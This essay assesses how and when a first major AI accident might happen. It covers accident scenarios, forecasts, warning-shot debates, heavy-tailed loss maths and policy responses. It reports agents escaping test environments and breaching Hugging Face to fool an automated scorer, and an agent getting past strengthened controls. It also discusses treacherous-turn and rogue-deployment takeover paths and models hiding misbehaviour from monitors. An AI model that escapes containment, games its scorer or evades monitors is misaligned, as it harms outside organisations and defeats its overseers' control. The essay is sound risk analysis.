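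Air accidents are much easier to notice and explain. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and investigators can recover the flight recorders. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, an autopilot resists the pilots' corrections after a wiring fault, and the plane hits a hotel. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had already shown that conventional software can overpower a crew. But regulators demand strong evidence before they let a learned model control an airliner, so aviation is one of the less likely places for a first AI accident.

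### A power or telephone network fails

Software that schedules power stations could cause a blackout if it acted on false data. In Arnold and Toner's scenario, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed. The data show far too much electricity on the grid, so the software shuts down several plants within seconds. In a follow-up scenario, a corrected version of the software runs the turbines so hard during a heat wave that dozens break, because its designers left wear out of its calculations.

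The closest precedent is the blackout of 14 August 2003. A software bug had silenced the alarms in a control room in Ohio, so operators didn't notice that power lines were failing after touching trees. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. The estimated cost in the United States was between $4 billion and $10 billion. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later calculated that about 90 more people than usual had died in New York City.

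The bug alone would have done little harm, but trees had grown too close to the lines, and neighbouring operators couldn't see enough of the grid to stop the failure from spreading. The official investigation took about eight months and found several causes. If AI had run the alarms, people would probably still be arguing about its share of the blame. The 90 deaths appear only in statistics, so newspapers would have missed most of them.

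A telephone outage would probably kill fewer people. In July 2022, a faulty change to the Canadian network Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day, and some couldn't reach emergency services. It would be hard to prove that a particular patient would have survived if the call had gone through.

An AI fault could cause either kind of outage only if an operator let a model change settings without approval and the separate equipment that protects the network failed or reacted too late. There is little public evidence that operators have let models make such changes without approval.

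### An intrusion keeps spreading

An agent that broke into one company in search of an answer could do far more damage if its code reached software that many organisations install, kept spreading without further help, and disabled machines or altered data once it arrived. The person who started it need not intend any of this. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that he meant to spread quietly. A design error made it copy itself far too often, and it slowed or crashed about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

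Modern networks give such a program many more targets. In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya, which they had hidden in an update to accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The hackers may not have intended much of the damage outside Ukraine.

The incidents of 2026 support only the first part of this scenario. Agents broke into companies, but when one tried to push malware to software developers, a person rejected it.

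It would probably take a long time to identify who or what was behind the intrusion, as it did at Hugging Face, and even longer to link a death to it. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. About a year later, one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a long wait for a test result had been one of several factors in a patient's death.

### Evidence and imagination

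The sizes in this table are rough judgments based on the precedents.

| Accident | Plausible size of a first case | What has happened | What has not publicly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or corrupted data | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | An agent deleted a live database, and ordinary software deleted data at large providers | An agent deleting many customers' data at a large provider |
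| Trading errors | Up to about $1 billion at one firm | Faulty programs and similar strategies caused large losses | A crash that began with a shared flaw in AI agents |
| Faulty update | A few deaths in medicine, or more than 100 in an airliner | Conventional software killed patients and passengers | Mass deaths from an update to a learned model |
| Power or telephone outage | Billions of dollars and up to about 100 deaths | Conventional software contributed to both kinds of outage | A large outage that an AI system caused |
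| Spreading intrusion | Anything from a clean-up bill to billions of dollars | Agents broke into companies uninstructed, and human-made malware spread worldwide | An agent's code spreading and doing damage by itself |

Accidental data deletion has the best evidence, since AI agents have already made this mistake and companies are giving them more access. A spreading intrusion has the next best. In the other three cases, the damage is well documented, but AI's role in it is still mostly hypothetical. Losing data rarely kills anyone, so an accidental deletion is more likely to reach the threshold for financial losses than the one for deaths.

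### Forecasts that have come due

Arnold and Toner gave no deadline for their twelve scenarios and said the exact events might never occur, but they expected "many like them" in the coming years. Five years later, none of the twelve is publicly known to have happened in full, though several of the mechanisms have appeared. In one scenario, software at a chip factory has the goal of minimising unplanned outages on a packaging line, and it destroys the machines that supply the line so that the line never starts. OpenAI's agents similarly pursued a score in ways nobody wanted. In another scenario, ambulance dispatchers see strange instructions and assume the AI is right, much as a Meta employee trusted an agent's wrong answer.

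The scenarios were less accurate about where AI would go wrong. None involves an agent that breaks out of a test or a long conversation with a chatbot. Arnold and Toner did warn elsewhere in their brief that simple question-and-answer interfaces could make untrained users too trusting, which is close to what Wan's parents allege. Their research centre, CSET, has since published *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which uses more than 200 real cases to describe how harm arises.

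In December 2024 the investor Rob Toews predicted in his Forbes column that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. *10 AI Predictions for 2025* (2024), from his firm Radical Ventures, includes the same prediction. The column's longer text, which appears on the prediction market Manifold under *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, describes a model that might secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities. Toews expected people to stop it before it did any real harm. At one point Manifold's traders put the chance that Toews would judge himself right at 40%. (This Manifold is unrelated to the security company that keeps a ledger of agent incidents.)

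A year later, Toews (2025) marked the forecast "Wrong" in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. The best candidate was a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, but he excluded it because the hackers had set the goals. By the same strict and consistent reading of his words, the forecast came true in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although they knew the attack was outside their task. Toews described the kind of event well and was only months early, and he may not have been even that early, since similar cases from 2025 may be in logs that nobody has read.

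The research company Forrester predicted in October 2025 that a company's use of AI agents would cause a publicly disclosed data breach in 2026 and lead to dismissals. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington thought firing people would be unfair, because such breaches result from "a cascade of failures" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). The prediction of a breach looks right, though the two best examples each have a weakness. Meta denied that anyone had mishandled user data in its forum incident, and the Hugging Face breach came from another company's tests. Public accounts of the two cases mention no dismissals, so the full forecast has not come true so far, with a few weeks of 2026 left.

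Forecasters on the website Metaculus were right about two narrower questions, both with a deadline at the end of 2024. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) was about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack. Their final estimate was 1%, and no such disaster happened. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) was about a major cyberattack that used language models in an important way. Forecasters gave this almost no chance, and it didn't happen either. This is weak evidence of skill, because forecasters could keep lowering their estimates as the deadline approached and nothing happened.

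### Forecasts that are still open

| Event | Deadline | Estimate | Date of estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
| An AI malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
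| An AI malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| $1 billion in damage as a direct result of an AI's actions, counting each death as $10 million | End of 2026 | 25% | October 2025 | Manifold |
| The same | End of 2030 | 71% | October 2025 | Manifold |
| Over $100 million in damage from a loss of control | End of 2026 | 22% | April 2026 | Manifold |

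The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Assuming the 50-death or $100 billion event happens at all, the typical expert and superforecaster gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall probabilities of the event gives roughly 16–18% by 2031 and 31–35% by 2035. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They finished answering in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they might give higher figures today.

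Metaculus' 80% is less alarming than it looks because its financial threshold is only a hundredth as high. If both groups are roughly right, at least 60 of the 80 percentage points must come from events that cost more than $1 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. A first accident of this size would then most likely be an expensive failure with few or no deaths, which also fits the evidence about deleted data.

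There are good reasons to distrust the 80% forecast. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* explains that the question requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly and excludes events caused by human negligence, such as poor monitoring. Uber's fatal crash would probably not count, and neither would most of the accidents in this section. Forecasters who applied the rule strictly should surely have given a much lower number. The number of forecasters was also small. In January 2025, when the forecast was 75%, 135 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. A second Metaculus question, about an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, had only 36 forecasters in December 2024, when its forecast was 25%. The forecast rose to 40% within a year, possibly because a few people changed their minds.

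Markets with few traders can give inconsistent probabilities. Traders on Manifold once gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people by the end of 2028, but a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The first figure shouldn't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is more useful because it gives a probability for each year. Traders put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. If 2026 ends without such an event, these figures imply a 27% chance for 2027 alone (20 of the remaining 75 percentage points). No publicly known event has met the criteria so far. Published accounts of this year's agent incidents report no loss above $100 million, so Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* also seems likely to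 resolve "no".

The highest expert estimates come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 specialists. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations add no new safeguards. Catastrophic could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, cyberattacks and weapons.

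If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The risks clearly overlap, which would lower that figure, though not below the highest chance given to any single risk. The method may also have pushed the numbers up. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. An expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and people who divide points among categories tend to give something to each. The result is also a poor forecast of an accident because it includes intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which can happen without any system malfunctioning.

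Forecasters with good records don't agree about mass deaths either. Members of Samotsvety (2024), a group known for winning forecasting competitions, gave estimates of the risk from AI that ranged from 1% to 40% and combined to 9.7%. One member reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

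## Whether small accidents will come before large ones

If AI reliably caused small accidents before large ones, forecasters could settle many of their disagreements by waiting. They could count the small accidents, estimate how soon a larger one should follow, and still have time to act. Many people who study AI risk hope for at least one "warning shot", an accident short of catastrophe that makes many people take a larger danger seriously. Others doubt that one would come in time, or that people would recognise it.

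### Why clumsy systems should fail first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is great at it. The same reasoning applies to harm, so a weaker AI system will probably try to rob a bank and get caught before a stronger one gets away with it.

An early failure is more likely when there are many AI systems, because the first to act will be the one that most overestimates its chances. Suppose that 100 systems would each need ten years of preparation to seize power from people, but each misjudges the time by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two years. On average, the most overconfident system would act after about five years, much too early to succeed. With only three such systems, the first attempt would come after about eight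 years and would be more dangerous. The example assumes independent errors, which copies of the same model would not make.

Minor failures also outnumber severe ones. In the invented example at the start, one uncaught fault in 1,000 was severe, so there is a 99% chance that the first ten uncaught faults are all minor. It is reasonable to expect small accidents first from ordinary mistakes, such as wrong doses and deleted files, which the software does not try to hide.

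In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects a slow catastrophe in which society pursues easily measured goals and neglects more important ones. People waiting for an accident could miss this, because no single event would mark it. He also thinks that training may produce systems that seek influence, and that these could quickly make things much worse.

### Why a dangerous system might give no warning

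In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful aims behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and stops behaving well once it is strong enough to resist them. Until then, its record looks the same as a safe system's.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines how developers could accidentally produce AI systems that hide their misbehaviour. In his scenario, AI systems fake research data, steal money from bank accounts and manipulate the people who train them. Developers train the systems against each kind of misbehaviour they discover, and the number of known incidents falls. Someone at an AI company concludes from this decline that a large enough model would never cause an incident. A colleague replies that the models may have become more patient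 and better at avoiding detection.

The chart could be misleading. In a hypothetical case, if one generation of models misbehaves 1,000 times a year and monitors catch 90% of the cases, the company sees 900. If the next generation misbehaves 1,500 times a year and monitors catch 10%, the company sees 150. Known incidents would fall by 83% even though actual incidents rose by half.

Karnofsky offers this as an illustration, not as evidence that developers are already in this position. But OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model it released in November 2026, showed that the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch can change from one model to the next.

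### Patched bugs and jokes

People may not treat even a visible failure as a warning. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users and tried to manipulate others. Gwern points out in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny and turned them into songs and memes. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated the behaviour as a bug to patch.

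Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether they narrowly escaped disaster or the danger was exaggerated all along. An early attempt at deception will also look amateurish, like a small child's threat to kill someone. After a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant, investigators usually find many earlier warnings that people had reasons to ignore. NASA misread such a warning when it took the partial erosion of the shuttle's O-rings as evidence of a safety margin.

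This definition makes warnings seem rarer than they are because it excludes accidents that hurt someone. Even an accident that hurts one person can alert people to the risk of worse accidents. For example, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give further reasons for doubt in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen both, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug. Both signs had appeared in their least worrying form, as rare behaviour in artificial tests. They also warn that people might draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon,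 AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself against pandemics.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from the newsletter Digital Spirits, gives a more recent example. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story reached front pages and briefly seemed likely to change minds. According to the newsletter, people ignored nearly all such signals over the next nine months.

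### Which ability comes first

The two sides disagree most about whether AI systems will become able to cause a disaster before they can judge when an attempt would fail or attract attention. If so, people should see many failed attempts. But if AI systems first learn to behave well whenever someone may be watching, the first attempt that people see could succeed.

Two features of current AI make early failures more likely. Models are much better at some tasks than others, so a model may be able to break into a network but not cover its tracks. Developers also replace models every few months, so a model with harmful aims has less reason to wait for a better moment to act.

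The break-in at Hugging Face fits this expectation, because OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to take over servers but hardly tried to hide from people. However, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, so the break-in may not show how well they could have hidden.

A faulty dosing tool or a badly written trading program isn't designed to behave differently when people are watching, so its small failures should usually come before its large ones.

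### Three hundred harmless accidents for every serious injury

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. For every workplace accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. People drew this as a pyramid and concluded that a company could prevent the few accidents at the top by reducing the many at the bottom.

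The conclusion is sound if small and large accidents have the same causes. Someone who slips on a wet floor may bruise a knee or fracture a skull, so drier floors prevent both. But refinery explosions have different causes from slips. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving personal injury rate for evidence that the plant itself was safe. In April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded and killed 11 workers while managers were aboard to celebrate seven years without a lost-time accident.

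Heinrich's ratio doesn't fit AI either. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. If 30,000 of them were harmless, his ratio would imply about 100 major injuries, but nobody has reported any from these incidents. Testers deliberately provoked many of the incidents, and most AI agents work on software, where a mistake rarely injures anyone.

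A forecaster can learn from small failures by counting those that could have led to the large accident. For example, to estimate the risk that a provider will permanently lose data, a forecaster could count the times an agent deleted live data and someone restored it from a backup. Counting rude chatbot answers wouldn't help, because they could stop entirely without changing that risk.

### The largest accident so far

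Small accidents may come first and still reveal little about how bad a large one will be. People often treat the worst accident on record as roughly the worst that can happen. This works for things like human height, where the tallest person in a large crowd is only slightly taller than the next. Losses from accidents are often heavy-tailed, which means that enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

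*(m / x)^α*

where *m* is the smallest loss in the data and α (alpha) shows how quickly larger losses become rare. Nuclear accidents ten times as costly as others were only about 3.5 times as rare, which corresponds to an α of about 0.55. In a 2010 study of stolen personal data, Maillart and Sornette found an α of about 0.7 for the number of people affected, so a theft ten times as large was about five times as rare.

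Suppose that 100 AI accidents have happened, that the most expensive cost $100 million, and that another 100 follow under the same conditions. The chance that the record falls is one half, because the worst of the 200 is equally likely to be in either group. The chance that at least one new accident costs ten times the old record, or $1 billion, is approximately

*g / (g + k)*

where *g* is the number of new accidents divided by the number of old ones, and *k* is how many times rarer an accident becomes when its cost is ten times as high.

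| New accidents | How much rarer a tenfold loss is | Chance of a loss of at least $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 times | 1% |
| 100 | 3.5 times, as with nuclear accidents | 22% |
| 300 | 3.5 times | 46% |

The same record of 100 accidents is therefore consistent with very different risks. Past averages are just as unreliable. When α is below 1, the average loss never settles, because sooner or later a new loss exceeds all earlier losses combined. Real losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, but that limit is far above the loss from any AI accident so far.

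Nobody has enough data to estimate α for AI accidents, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that severity depended partly on luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack on Hugging Face caused no major damage, but that the same attack on a different target could have caused far more.

### What investigators learn from a crash

An early accident is useful only if somebody finds out what caused it. Aviation investigates accidents better than almost any other industry. Under international rules, investigators try to prevent future crashes and leave blame to the courts. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the airlines and their regulator, can demand evidence, and publishes its findings. Yudkowsky and Soares say the result is fewer than one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours.

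Yudkowsky and Soares describe how NASA recovered from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in January 1967. Engineers identified the probable source as a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had fed the flames, and the pressure inside had kept the hatch shut. NASA could correct each fault, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that NASA could learn from the fire because its design was already close to working and its engineers understood every part. They write that AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

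That contrast is a little too sharp for 2026, because OpenAI traced some of its agents' behaviour to particular tricks that training had rewarded. But the outside investigators could not examine the training to confirm this, and they were there by OpenAI's invitation, whereas an airline can't refuse an NTSB investigation.

People who disagree about the breach have asked for similar remedies. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar, who thinks commentators have over-dramatised it, writes that he would prefer a dry, NTSB-style investigation report. In an opinion piece summarised by the news site AInauten, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who expect more dangerous incidents, called for an agency that can fully investigate them.

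### When disasters led to treaties

Governments learn from disasters less reliably than engineers do. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, examined several famous cases to see when a shock led to an international agreement.

| Event | International response | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews from 1982 | Almost no radiation escaped, and other countries saw an American problem |
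| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists had warned since 1974, and industry had profitable substitutes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and a trusted agency could draft treaties |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Binding pandemic agreement, 2025 | Countries disputed the origin, and the United States stayed out |

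The newsletter concludes that five conditions help an accident lead to binding international rules: an existing institution with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. Chernobyl met most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Fukushima received the same top severity rating in 2011 but led only to a non-binding action plan.

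With five conditions and so few cases, a researcher could explain almost any outcome afterwards. The newsletter calls its list a rough map, not a predictive model. The content of the treaties matters too. The two quick conventions after Chernobyl dealt with warning other countries and helping them after an accident. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

Even a modest accident can prepare people to respond to a worse one. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute had little influence abroad until after Chernobyl, when it became the model for a worldwide association.

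A prepared response may also have little to do with the event that prompts it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for a ban beforehand.

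In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company telling him that governments won't intervene effectively until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered a disaster of that size the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible one.

### What changed after Hugging Face

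The breach at Hugging Face met only some of the five conditions. Everyone soon knew whose agents were responsible, although people still argue about why the agents did it. The agents also reached computers in several countries but did little harm there. No international body has the standing in AI that the IAEA had in nuclear power in 1986.

Companies responded most quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training, restricted internet access and told staff to stop suspicious runs sooner, while Anthropic searched its old records. But they kept building and releasing more capable models. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies could no longer guarantee, with current systems, that agents would stay inside their test environments. Less than three weeks later, an OpenAI agent got past the company's strengthened controls.

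American politicians proposed much more than they adopted. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu presented as a response to models that escape their guardrails. *AI #185* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September. The federal measures that took effect, such as the White House accord and the agencies' ten practices for handling control incidents, were voluntary. No binding international treaty on AI accidents has followed so far. Even bills that fail could give legislators a text to start from after a worse accident.

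Some companies took the breach as a reason to spread capable AI more widely, whereas Sanders and Casar wanted to stop its development. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance after Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model to analyse the attack. More than 40 organisations promised to develop and share open tools for defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

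### How serious a warning it was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most alarming assessment of anyone with direct access to the evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the breach with the reward hacking that developers had reported six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She writes that, with that reward hacking as the starting point, the breach "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

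She fears that another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the software meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of how it builds future systems. If governments and armed forces also depended on these systems, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

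At the end of August 2026, Cotra thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then. Her "50%" describes how far along a path the incident feels to her, not a probability. Nobody knows how long the rest of the path is or whether AI will follow it, and a large jump may be followed by a smaller one.

Sceptics see a more familiar kind of failure. The security company Bitdefender blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its test system and rejects the idea that an AI broke through robust protection. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* says the agents mostly used techniques human hackers already use, such as stealing passwords and exploiting known kinds of flaw. Both companies sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to see a security problem, but the facts support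 the criticism of OpenAI's isolation. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* adds that about 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, so the incident is weaker evidence about the products people can buy.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, gave Scientific American an explanation that fits both readings. He said companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If he is right, better isolation would have prevented the attack, but developers will keep needing stronger isolation.

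Sceptics would expect better security to end such incidents. Cotra expects future groups of agents could hide their activity better, and she isn't sure people will get another warning this clear. A year without known escapes would therefore fit both views. To distinguish between the two views, investigators would need to search a company's logs for hidden activity, using tools the agents could not have altered.
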